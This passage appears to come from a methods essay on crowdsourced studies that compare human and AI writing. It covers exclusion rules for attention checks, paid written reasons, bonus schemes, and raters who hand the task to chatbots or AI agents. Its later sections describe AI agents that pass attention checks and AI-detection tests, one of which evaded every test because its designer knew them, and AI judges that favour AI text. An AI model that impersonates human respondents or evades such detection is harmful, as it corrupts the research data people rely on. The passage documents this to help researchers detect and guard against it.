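Failure rates depend on where raters are recruited. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, a 2025 comparison, gave people on several platforms the same three attention checks. Requiring people to pass at least two removed almost nobody on Mechanical Turk or Prolific, but it removed between a fifth and a quarter of people on Qualtrics and in one of two Pollfish samples. The differences grew when people had to pass all three.

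Mechanical Turk does well in this comparison, which is surprising given its reputation. An earlier comparison of about 4,000 people, *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, found low-quality data there even among workers with high approval ratings. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and flagged 83.7% of 49 Mechanical Turk workers for AI use, compared with 8% of 50 people on Prolific. Experienced workers may have learned to recognise standard checks, and AI tools can pass some of them, so a low failure rate is weak evidence that people on a platform read carefully.

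Careless workers can keep high approval ratings partly because researchers are reluctant to reject bad work. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) attributes this reluctance to fear of poor reviews from workers. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation across six online recruitment platforms* points out that academic researchers also usually have to pay everyone who finishes.

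### How strict to be

An attention check can keep a careless rater or remove an attentive one. Suppose a study includes three known-answer pairs and keeps only people who get all three right. A random clicker has a 0.5³, or 12.5%, chance of passing. An attentive rater who gets each pair right 95% of the time has a 0.95³, or 85.7%, chance, so the rule wrongly removes 14.3% of such raters.

If 10% of all raters are careless, the careless share of those who remain is:

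(0.10 × 0.125) / (0.10 × 0.125 + 0.90 × 0.857) ≈ 1.6%

The rule removes most careless raters, but it excludes about 22% of the sample, and roughly 60% of those excluded were paying attention. Other rules do better, as the table below shows under the same assumptions, including a 95% chance that an attentive rater passes any one check.

| Rule for staying in the study | Random clickers kept | Attentive raters removed | Careless share of those kept |
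|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of two pairs right | 75% | 0.25% | 7.7% |
| At least two of three pairs right | 50% | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| All three pairs right | 12.5% | 14.3% | 1.6% |
| At least five of six pairs right | 10.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| At least three of four content questions right (four options each) | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

Using more attention checks and allowing raters some mistakes works better than using a few checks and allowing none. In a study of long texts, six known-answer pairs would add a lot of reading, but four content questions add very little because they cover texts raters should already have read.

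The calculations assume that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. That won't be true if a rater is tired or reads English poorly. A confusing check can also cause many attentive raters to fail, so researchers should test each check on a few careful readers and drop any that those readers often get wrong.

Haverals and Martin removed only people who failed both check pairs, the most lenient rule in the table. Someone choosing at random would fail both 25% of the time. If all 22 people they removed were choosing at random, about 88 such people probably entered the study and about 66, or 12% of the final sample, stayed in it. The 3.8% exclusion rate could therefore greatly understate how many raters were careless.

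### Whom the checks remove

Attentive raters who fail the checks may differ from those who pass. Suppose 30% of a study's raters speak English as a second language and get each known-answer pair right 85% of the time, while native speakers get 95% right. If the study keeps only those who get all three pairs right, 61% of the second-language raters stay, compared with 86% of the native speakers. The second-language share of the sample falls from 30% to 23%. If 70% of second-language raters and 50% of native speakers prefer the AI text, its win rate falls from 56% to 54.7%. A larger sample wouldn't correct this small change.

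Removing people who disagree with the majority is riskier. *Brexit Means Brexit* had groups of workers label Reddit posts by their stance on Brexit, and removed anyone who matched the majority of the other workers less than 25% of the time. This can make sense when a post's stance is usually clear. In a choice between two stories, a random clicker would match the majority about half the time and stay in the study, while the rule would remove readers who consistently like what most others dislike.

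Exclusions can also bias a comparison between groups. Abel and Johnson asked readers who had said a certain line in the story. About 14% of those who thought a human wrote the story had forgotten, compared with 21% of those who saw the AI label. Excluding everyone who forgot would have left an unusually attentive selection of readers in the AI-label group, so the two groups would no longer have been comparable.

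Attention checks are safer when they come before people learn which group they are in. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three studies with nearly 77,000 participants, who had to pass a writing test before the experiment began. A few people (1.7% to 3.5%) still dropped out after joining a group, and there was some evidence that the dropout rate differed between groups. A study of AI labels could check attention with an unlabelled practice pair.

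*URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), a study of phishing emails, used no attention checks. It cited earlier research that checks don't seem to improve data from Prolific and can make people more attentive than usual because they fear a trick. The extra attention is a bigger problem in a study of how people normally read email than in one that asks raters to read closely. Checks that resemble the ordinary task should also cause less suspicion than a sudden instruction to choose B.

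Another option is to remove less data for each failed check. In *Social Story Frames* (2025), people rated the plausibility of ten inferences about each story, and the researchers sometimes planted one that was plainly implausible. If someone rated it as likely, the researchers discarded all ten of that person's ratings for the story but kept the person in the study. This suits people whose attention lapses occasionally, but someone who never reads will still contribute the ratings that pass by luck.

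### Fixing the rule in advance

Researchers who choose the exclusion rule after seeing the results can turn a chance difference into a finding, even without meaning to. Suppose 300 raters each judge one pair and 165 choose the AI text, a win rate of 55%, which isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers then try a rule that removes 20 raters for reasons unrelated to their preferences. If no more than 8 of those 20 chose the AI text, the win rate rises to at least 56.1% and becomes significant.

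This will happen by luck about 12% of the time. If the researcher tries five unrelated rules, at least one will produce a significant result about 48% of the time. Real rules often flag the same people, so the risk would be lower, but researchers can also combine reading times, failed checks and odd answer patterns in more than five ways.

For a study with 12 pairs, a researcher could register this rule before collecting data. After each of four pairs, raters must answer a four-option question about the second half of a text. The researcher removes all the judgments of anyone who gets fewer than three of the four questions right, and recruits a replacement. Nobody is removed for reading quickly or for disagreeing with other raters. The decision to pay a rater is separate from the decision to use their answers.

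A study should report how many people started, finished and failed the attention checks, along with the win rate before and after exclusions. If a paper gives only the win rate after exclusions, readers can still work out how much the removed judgments could have changed it. If a share e of the judgments was removed and the win rate among the rest is W, the win rate for all judgments lies between (1 − e) × W and (1 − e) × W + e.

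Haverals and Martin's raters chose the AI version 55.3% of the time when the texts were unlabelled. If 3.8% of that group failed the checks, the AI win rate with everyone included would be between 53.2% and 57.0%, depending on how the excluded raters chose, so a majority would still prefer the AI version. If the researchers had removed 15.5% of the judgments, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the range would be 46.7% to 62.2%, and a majority could have preferred the human version.

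## Asking for written reasons and paying for them

A rater who hasn't read two stories will struggle to explain a preference between them, so requiring a reason can partly serve as an attention check. Chakrabarty and colleagues required a reason for every choice, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made notes optional.

A required reason could improve ratings by making people read more closely before they choose. It could put off people who want to finish quickly, which would leave a more careful group. It could also deter guessing by making raters worry about being caught. All three effects could occur even if nobody read the reasons. The researcher can also check the reasons and discard ratings that come with bad ones.

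### Copying out a passage

The most detailed test of required reasons comes from research on web search. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) showed Mechanical Turk workers a search query, a description of what the searcher wanted and a web page. Workers rated the page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". One version of the task asked only for this rating, while the other also required workers to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating.

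In both versions, five workers judged each of 700 pages for $0.05 a page. The researchers used no attention checks and admitted anyone who wanted to take part. They then compared the ratings with those of official assessors from TREC, a long-running programme for testing search engines, counting each page only as relevant or not.

| | Rating only | Rating and copied passage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
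| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The researchers ignored the content of the passages when they calculated these figures, so the gain can't come from discarding bad answers. Workers may have read more closely, careless workers may have left, and some may have feared being caught, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

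Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. If workers were right 65% of the time and made their mistakes independently, two of them would agree on about 55% of pages, a kappa of roughly 0.1. A kappa of 0.61 suggests that they mostly made the same mistakes. But combining five workers raised accuracy from 65% to 86%, and a group vote can't correct mistakes that most of the group shares. The difference between the two versions of the task is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

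The two-second difference in time applies only to workers who completed at least 20 pages, who were 8% of the workers but supplied about half of the judgments. Everyone was slow at first, and times fell more gradually when workers had to copy a passage. A preference study with 12 pairs per person would end before anyone had that much practice. McDonnell and colleagues cite an earlier study of film reviews in which marking the supporting phrases took trusted annotators twice as long as giving the label alone.

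### Did better workers choose the task with reasons?

In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis and acknowledged a problem with paying the same for both versions. Workers who expected the copying to take longer may have avoided that version, given up on it or rushed through it. If the least patient workers stayed away, some of the 15-point gain in accuracy came from a change in who took part.

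The researchers checked whether experience could explain the gain, using the 43% of the data that hadn't been lost. Accuracy rose from 61.5% without passages to 74.7% with them among workers who had judged fewer than 20 pages, and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced workers. Experienced workers also did a similar share of the work in both versions, so experience doesn't seem to be the explanation. But workers who have judged the same number of pages can differ a lot in how careful they are, and this check wouldn't detect that.

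Random assignment would be a better test. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) describes how to do this on Mechanical Turk when workers can see what each task involves before accepting it. The researchers paid people $0.05 to agree to hear about future tasks. They then assigned these people to groups at random, posted a separate task for each group that only its members could see, and emailed everyone a link. People could still ignore the link or quit, so the researchers checked that similar numbers finished in each group.

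Who drops out matters even more in a preference study, because people who dislike writing aren't necessarily bad readers. Suppose 60% of raters write easily and choose the AI text 45% of the time, while the other 40% find writing hard and choose it 60% of the time. The AI text's win rate is then 51%. If half of the second group leaves because they have to give reasons, the win rate falls to 49% without any rater's preferences changing.

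### Filtering and reviewing the answers

McDonnell and colleagues expected accurate workers to copy similar passages, so they tried removing ratings whose passages resembled nobody else's. For each page, a program scored every pair of passages by how much text they shared, then rounded the highest score down to a multiple of 10 to set a cut-off. For example, a highest score of 87 out of 100 gave a cut-off of 80. The program kept only the ratings whose passages scored at least the cut-off against some other passage. This raised the combined accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%.

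The filter lowered accuracy in a larger follow-up, *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), which collected nearly 25,000 judgments with copied passages on a newer set of pages. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 77.9% with a simple majority vote, and from 79.8% to 74.9% with a method that gives more weight to workers who seem reliable.

Every worker in the follow-up had to copy a passage, so the follow-up doesn't test whether that requirement helped. It does show that other parts of the design can matter as much. In a side test with 370 pages, letting workers finish one topic before starting another raised combined accuracy from 67.3% to 78.1%, a bigger gain than the six points that copied passages added to the combined ratings in the first experiment.

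This kind of filter is a bad idea for questions of taste, even if it works for web pages. One reader may like a story for its dialogue and another for its last line. If everyone else quotes the opening, the filter removes both for having unusual reasons.

The passages were more informative when people read them. Two of the researchers examined 200 pages on which the crowd disagreed with the official assessors, and sided with the assessors on only 51.5%. They attributed 21.5% of the cases to mistakes by the assessors and 20% to legitimate differences in judgment. A researcher who has only the ratings can't distinguish these causes and may count every disagreement as the crowd's error.

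McDonnell and colleagues also had other workers review the first worker's answer. Reviewers saw the page, the rating and the copied passage. They kept or changed the rating and explained why in their own words. In one case, the first worker had rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but had copied a passage about dogs that needed homes. The reviewer noticed the mismatch and changed the rating.

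The first workers were wrong about 22% of the pages. The reviewers corrected 82% of these mistakes and introduced no new ones. One worker with one reviewer reached 85% accuracy, and one worker with four reviewers reached 96%.

Showing reviewers another reader's choice and reason before they choose would be misleading for preferences. A reviewer may find the reason persuasive and agree without having judged the texts separately. Reviewers can still be useful if they check only whether a reason describes the texts accurately and leave the choice alone.

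### Reasons when there is no right answer

McDonnell and colleagues could count how many ratings were right. Nobody can do that for a choice between two short stories, so higher agreement might be the only visible benefit of asking for reasons. Agreement can rise because raters are reading more carefully or because they all switch to the features that are easiest to explain.

Copied passages also support some judgments better than others. A passage about adopting a dog shows that a page covers the subject, but no passage can show that a page leaves it out. Kutlu and colleagues found that some workers who judged a page irrelevant wrote "N/A" instead of copying anything. In about 10% of cases, workers used a stock phrase the researchers had provided for pages whose text didn't help. A reader who thinks a story lacks tension or starts too slowly would have the same difficulty.

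Raters can express such objections in their own words, but the evidence that free-text reasons improve ratings is weaker. Kutlu and colleagues review several earlier attempts. Alonso found that requiring open-ended comments led many workers to submit unhelpful text that was hard to remove automatically. Chang and colleagues asked people labelling images to justify their answers, but the justifications alone didn't improve accuracy.

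Drapeau and colleagues had workers justify an answer, read an argument for the opposite answer and then reconsider. Accuracy generally rose, but spending the same money on more workers raised it further.

In *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), workers who disagreed debated the question in a live chat. On a task about extracting facts from sentences, the debates improved the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for Drapeau's single round of written arguments. These gains came from workers correcting one another on questions with right answers. A debate about which story is better would instead change the preferences the study is meant to measure.

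The same researchers tried selecting workers whose justifications scored as more complex on a readability formula. In pilot tests, this had little effect on quality and greatly reduced the number of available workers.

Free-text reasons can be hard to interpret, and a chatbot can write them. Clark's workers cited the same feature as evidence for opposite conclusions. A reasonable compromise is to have raters copy a short phrase from each text and add a sentence about why it mattered. A program can confirm that the phrases appear in the texts, but raters could still copy from the opening lines without reading further, so someone should read a sample of the answers.

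### Does explaining a preference change it?

Psychologists have found that people who analyse their reasons sometimes end up with different preferences. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams and rate them. Before rating, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their major.

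Ratings by the students who wrote about their majors had a correlation of 0.55 with the ratings of trained experts, compared with only 0.11 for students who explained their feelings about the jams. Wilson and Schooler suggest that explaining a preference can lead people to focus on poor criteria and then base their choice on them. For example, chunkiness is easy to mention even if it had little to do with whether someone liked the jam.

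A second experiment had 243 students choose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. Evaluating many attributes also made people see less difference between the courses. This is another reason to ask which text is better before asking about grammar, style and plot.

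The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out weaknesses in the jam experiment. Students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had given, possibly because they wanted to appear consistent. Most of them tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up the tastes or relied on memory. In an early version, five people gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and their ratings were closer to the experts', but that sample is too small to be conclusive.

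Later researchers often failed to replicate a related finding that people make better complex decisions after a distraction than after conscious thought. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, report more failures. The MIT Press Reader describes an experiment with almost 400 people in which about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had time to think. These results weaken the case for avoiding thought in general, but they don't show whether writing down reasons changes a preference.

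People who compare texts can reread them while they write their reasons, which removes the memory problem in the jam experiment. But they may still find some qualities much easier to name than others. Most readers can point to a spelling mistake or a cliché, while fewer can explain why a paragraph has a pleasing rhythm. This could raise the AI text's win rate, because clear, tidy prose is easy to praise, or lower it, because stock phrases are easy to quote as faults. A rater looking for something to say may also start to wonder whether a machine wrote one of the texts, which would partly undo the blinding.

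Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a preference changed by reflection might be better informed, though they suggest that the change can have negative consequences. Wilson and Schooler judged preferences against expert opinion, which makes sense for a study of professional quality. If the aim is to find out what ordinary readers enjoy, a shift towards or away from the experts would be a distortion, because readers don't usually write a justification before buying a book.

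Direct evidence about choices between texts is hard to find. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of AI answers and had them pick a reason for each choice from a short list, such as "more accurate" or "more concise". The link between the reasons people picked and whether they agreed on the better answer fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). People who agreed were more likely to reread, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the answers at least twice. Everyone had to pick a reason, so the study doesn't show whether the requirement changed anyone's choice.

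A proper test would randomly assign raters to choose with or without giving reasons and compare the two win rates. Detecting a difference of five percentage points with 80% probability would take about 1,570 judgments in each group, and more if each person supplied several. Researchers who can't afford this can at least ask for the choice before the reasons and prevent raters from changing it. This fully protects only the first choice, because raters then know they will have to explain later ones and may pick the text that is easier to defend.

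### Ways to pay

There may be no study that varied pay for written reasons in a blinded comparison of human and AI writing. The best evidence on pay comes from other kinds of crowd work, where researchers could count mistakes.

The simplest arrangement is a flat fee that covers the time it takes to give a reason. McDonnell and colleagues first paid $0.10 for a rating with a copied passage and $0.05 for a rating alone, then paid $0.05 for both after seeing that experienced workers were just as fast with the passage as without it. Newer workers took longer when they had to copy a passage, so they earned less per hour for that version.

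The evidence is mixed on whether paying more than the time requires improves the work. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Mason and Watts in which higher pay led workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. But in their own experiment, Ho and colleagues found that a bonus improved the work. They paid 1,000 workers a base of $0.50 each to look for spelling mistakes in an article of 500 to 700 words, in which 20 had been planted. Workers who learned after accepting the task that everyone would get another $1 found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who got no bonus.

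Ho and colleagues suspect that their workers didn't know how good their work had to be to avoid rejection. Higher pay then gave them more to lose. In most earlier experiments the task was easy or the instructions made the standard clearer, so extra money had less effect.

A bonus for good work was just as effective in this experiment and cost less. Another group could earn the extra $1 only by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. They also found 1.3 more mistakes than the group without a bonus, but the average payment was $0.97 instead of $1.50. In a second task, 800 invited workers judged whether pairs of images were identical, and those with a performance bonus did better than those guaranteed the same maximum payment.

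The effect of a bonus depended on its size and how hard it was to earn. A bonus of $0.05 on a $0.50 task had little or no effect, and each additional $1 was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. Thresholds of 25% and 75% produced similar gains, although only the result for 75% was statistically significant. Requiring workers to find every mistake that others had found produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some gave up.

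Bonuses didn't help with every task. They made no clear difference when workers transcribed handwriting or recordings of people with strong accents. Workers who spent longer on these tasks didn't do noticeably better, so effort seems to have had little effect on quality. Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot with fixed pay to see whether people who take longer produce better work. If they don't, a bonus probably won't help.

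A bonus for written reasons would probably produce more detailed ones, because most people can write a fuller explanation if they try. It is unknown whether the bonus would also make raters choose more carefully. They might spend the extra effort describing a choice they had already made in a few seconds.

A researcher who offers a bonus for written reasons should tell raters how to earn it. The rule might be that a reason must correctly describe a specific detail from each text. Length, elegance and agreement with the researcher's opinion shouldn't count, or raters will write what they think the researcher wants to read. Whoever awards the bonuses shouldn't know which text an AI wrote.

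The threat of rejection also affects how hard people work. Ho and colleagues told some workers that they would be paid if they found at least one spelling mistake, which anyone could do within the first three lines. When no performance bonus was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without the guarantee. When a bonus was offered, the guarantee made no significant difference.

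That result supports guaranteeing the basic fee and paying a bonus for good reasons. Rejecting poor reasons would also put pressure on raters, but an honest rater who is rejected by mistake loses both the fee and some of their approval rating. Such rejections would do the most harm to people who write slowly or in a second language, even if they had read both texts closely. It is much safer to reject a reason that repeats the instructions or describes a different story than one that is merely short.

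Besides pay, what workers are told about a task can affect their work. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers to mark objects in medical images. They told one group nothing about the purpose and told a second that its work would be discarded. The second group found about 7% fewer of the objects than the first, although the pay was the same. A third group, told that it was helping cancer researchers find tumour cells, marked more images but wasn't significantly more accurate.

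Raters who believe that nobody will read their reasons may put less effort into writing them. If a person will read at least some of the reasons, the instructions should say so. Explaining the full purpose of the study is riskier, since it could reveal to raters that some of the texts are by AI.

### Paying raters to agree

Some researchers pay workers for matching other people's answers, which avoids the need for an answer key. Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk. Workers in the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers, and the two best schemes each added almost half an answer, according to the main result quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One scheme penalised workers for disagreeing with others. The other, the Bayesian Truth Serum, also asked workers to predict others' answers.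 According to the summary of *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters*, people performed best when their pay depended on anticipating their fellow workers' answers.

This works when the most likely answer for others to give is also the right one. In a choice between stories, it pays people to hide their own taste. Take a reader who prefers the human text but expects 65% of other raters to choose the AI text, with a $0.50 bonus for matching another rater chosen at random:

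expected bonus for choosing the human text = 0.35 × $0.50 = $0.175

expected bonus for choosing the AI text = 0.65 × $0.50 = $0.325

The reader earns $0.15 more on average by giving a false answer. If 60% of raters really prefer the AI text and half of the others switch to it, the win rate rises from 60% to 80%. The chance that two raters agree also rises, from 52% to 68%, so the scheme appears to have improved the data. Raters could also coordinate on something visible and irrelevant, such as always choosing the longer text.

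The disagreement that such a bonus suppresses is often genuine. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced many disagreements about which of two AI answers was better to sensible differences in what people wanted. For example, people often differed over how long an answer should be, and for some requests the better answer depended on personal taste.

Paying for reasons that match other people's has the same problem, because it rewards the most obvious comment. A researcher who wants raters to predict what others will prefer can ask them separately, after the last pair, and pay a bonus for accurate predictions. The rater's own choices then have no effect on the bonus.

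### What reasons cost

At $15 an hour, or $0.25 a minute, it costs $0.95 to have a rater read a pair of 450-word excerpts if the reading takes about 3.8 minutes. A reason that takes one minute to write adds $0.25 (26%), and one that takes two minutes adds $0.50 (53%). If the researcher asks for one-minute reasons but still pays $0.95, the rater's hourly pay falls to about $11.88.

The table gives the cost, before platform fees, of a study in which 100 people each judge 12 pairs. In the last row, half of the raters earn a $3 bonus for writing good reasons. This is close to the share in Ho's proofreading experiment, where 47% must have earned the bonus for the average payment to be $0.97.

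| What raters write | Average pay per rater | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | $11.40 | $1,140 |
| A reason for three of the 12 pairs | $12.15 | $1,215 |
| A reason for every pair | $14.40 | $1,440 |
| A reason for every pair, with a possible bonus | $15.90 | $1,590 |

Reasons for every pair also add 12 minutes to the session, which may cause more people to tire or leave.

The $1,440 for 1,200 judgments with reasons would buy about 1,516 judgments without them. Whether the reasons are worth it for the win rate alone depends on how many careless raters they remove or reform. If a share c of raters choose at random, a true lead over 50% shrinks by a factor of (1 − c), while random error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, n. The ability to detect a preference is therefore roughly proportional to:

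(1 − c) × √n

With 20% careless raters and no reasons, this is 0.8 × √1,516, or 31.1. To match that with 1,200 judgments, asking for reasons would have to halve the careless share, to about 10%. If fewer than about 11% of raters are careless initially, even removing all of them wouldn't make up for the lost judgments. The calculation assumes that judgments are independent and that asking for reasons doesn't change attentive raters' preferences.

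Paying for written reasons is easier to justify when the researcher also wants to know why a text lost. Even then, the study can ask for reasons after only three randomly selected pairs, without telling raters in advance which ones. Knowing that they might have to explain any choice could discourage careless clicking throughout the study, but this needs testing. One hundred raters would supply 300 reasons, and the careless share would need to fall only from 20% to about 17% to cover the cost.

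## Raters who use AI to do the task

A written reason can show that a rater read both texts, but only if the rater wrote it. Chatbots can now write a plausible reason in seconds, and they can also choose between the texts.

### From a polished reason to an automated rater

A rater who has read both stories and chosen one may ask a chatbot to tidy up the explanation or write it from scratch. The choice is still a human preference, but the explanation may not give the rater's actual reason. Another rater may give both stories to a chatbot and submit its choice, so the study records the chatbot's choice instead of a human preference. An AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself, may also complete the whole study for someone who collects the payment.

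An AI-written reason is weak evidence about whether the rater made the choice. A careful reader who writes English as a second language and wants help with grammar can submit the same smooth sentences as someone who read nothing. A study can help tell them apart by asking for the choice on one screen and the reason on the next, and recording when raters copy text. A rater who copied both stories before choosing may have let a chatbot choose, while one who started copying only afterwards probably made the choice themselves.

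### How common it is

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the best-known early estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts, then used keystroke records and a program trained to recognise AI text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Chatbots summarise well, and the researchers warned that the figure might not apply to other tasks.

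Later figures run from 1% to the 84% that *A Penny for Your Prompts* reported for Mechanical Turk, depending on the platform, the task and what counts as AI use. The lowest comes from the most direct evidence. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them by time to the workers' records of 712,930 submissions. An AI classifier then judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. (It agreed fairly well with a human annotator, with a kappa of 0.76.)

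About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and that share did not detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Workers used AI for more than writing, since 53% of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or another answer of a fixed type.

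The 1% could be too low, because three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have. It could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly. It is also an average over more than 127,000 studies, many of which probably asked for little or no writing.

Studies with open-ended questions have found more. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined keystrokes from 928 people in three Prolific studies in 2025. About 9% submitted text they couldn't have typed, despite measures to deter them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, one survey flagged 8% of people on Prolific, but only 2% when the researchers doubled its length. Each group had 50 people, so these figures represent four people and one person.

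Some of the highest estimates count any copying or pasting. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of people in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Many of the answers looked AI-written, but people also copy text for other reasons. Across the surveys in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that allowed pasting, 31% of people copied or pasted, while 23% met the researchers' stricter criteria for suspected AI use.

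A researcher who asks for written reasons on Prolific might plan for up to about 10% of raters to use AI. This is only a rough guide, because nobody has measured the rate for blinded comparisons of stories.

### Automated respondents

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood describes an AI agent he built that gave coherent survey answers and passed his attention checks and tests for detecting AI. He writes in the abstract, reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that the assumption "that a coherent response is a human response" is untenable.

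Westwood showed that an agent could complete a survey, but not that agents are doing so in large numbers. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent on a real platform would also need a credible account history and would have to avoid the platform's monitoring. They object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody else could test his claims. One of the five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

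Two large comparisons have since looked for AI agents among real respondents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 people from ten platforms and flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk as coming from agents, but 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like those of older scripted bots, whereas real AI agents did better than people on nearly every measure.

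According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded this study and supplied the detection tool. The tool caught all 125 test runs by AI agents and flagged none of 124 people. Westwood objected that outside researchers couldn't check it. Even if the test was sound, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.4%, given a sample of 124 people. The few detections outside Mechanical Turk could therefore all be false alarms, and the tool could have missed agents unlike those in the test.

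Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent comparison in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five that people rarely failed and agents often failed. The table shows how many respondents failed the best one, which checked typing patterns, and how many failed at least one of the five.

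| Respondents | Number | Failed the typing check | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

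Prolific's rate doesn't differ significantly from that of the people tested in person. The higher rates include some people who looked up or pasted answers, as well as agents. Mechanical Turk's rate is high in all three comparisons. The platform announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

Together, the five tests caught every commercial agent that worked from simple instructions and every agent that outside experts built without knowing what the tests were. One agent, whose designer knew the tests fully, evaded them every time. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so using it would have lost money. Cheaper models could make such agents profitable, and Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests.

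Ordinary attention checks offer less protection, because current models pass most of them. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, people who outsourced their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Failing a check is still a warning sign, though. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, only 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91% of the other participants. The researchers suspect that some used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through everything else.

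### Noise or bias

Raters who click at random pull the AI text's win rate towards 50%, but raters who let a model choose can push it past 50%, because AI judges often favour AI text. They did so in the product-description experiment that Żatuchin re-analysed.

Suppose readers are evenly split between the AI text and the human text, but 10% of the choices come from models that pick the AI text 85% of the time, about as often as in that experiment:

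0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 85% = 53.5%

With 1,200 independent judgments, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the study would report a statistically significant preference that its readers don't have. At Sehgal's rate of 1%, the models would add only about a third of a point.

The direction and size of the bias depend on the model and the texts. A model may favour AI writing less when comparing two stories than when comparing product descriptions. It may also choose the text that most readers prefer, which would exaggerate that text's real lead.

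Results from other kinds of survey confirm that AI answers can cause both noise and bias. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which 10% AI assistance shrank an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which 4.4% assistance inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues asked people how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. Mechanical Turk participants gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. When the researchers removed the suspected AI responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

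AI-written reasons can mislead researchers even when raters make their choices honestly. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected AI answers to one question had a median of four themes and 31 words, compared with one theme and 12 words for the others. The suspected AI answers also resembled one another more closely. If a researcher counts how often raters mention pacing or imagery, AI-written reasons could skew the counts toward the themes chatbots usually mention.

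### Detecting AI-written reasons

There may be no published error rates for current AI detectors on rationales of two or three sentences. The closest test is an old one, *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2023), which found that people could tell human from AI questionnaire answers 76% of the time and described the automatic detectors of the time as "completely unusable".

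Detectors have improved, but the evidence comes from much longer texts. Isley and colleagues ran two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on admissions essays written before ChatGPT's release, and both rarely labelled one as AI-written. GPTZero's false positives rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" and less confident labels. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the two detectors on 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written and 500 that it had labelled as human. Their labels differed on 118 of the 1,000 articles, and 108 of those were articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written and GPTZero labelled as human.

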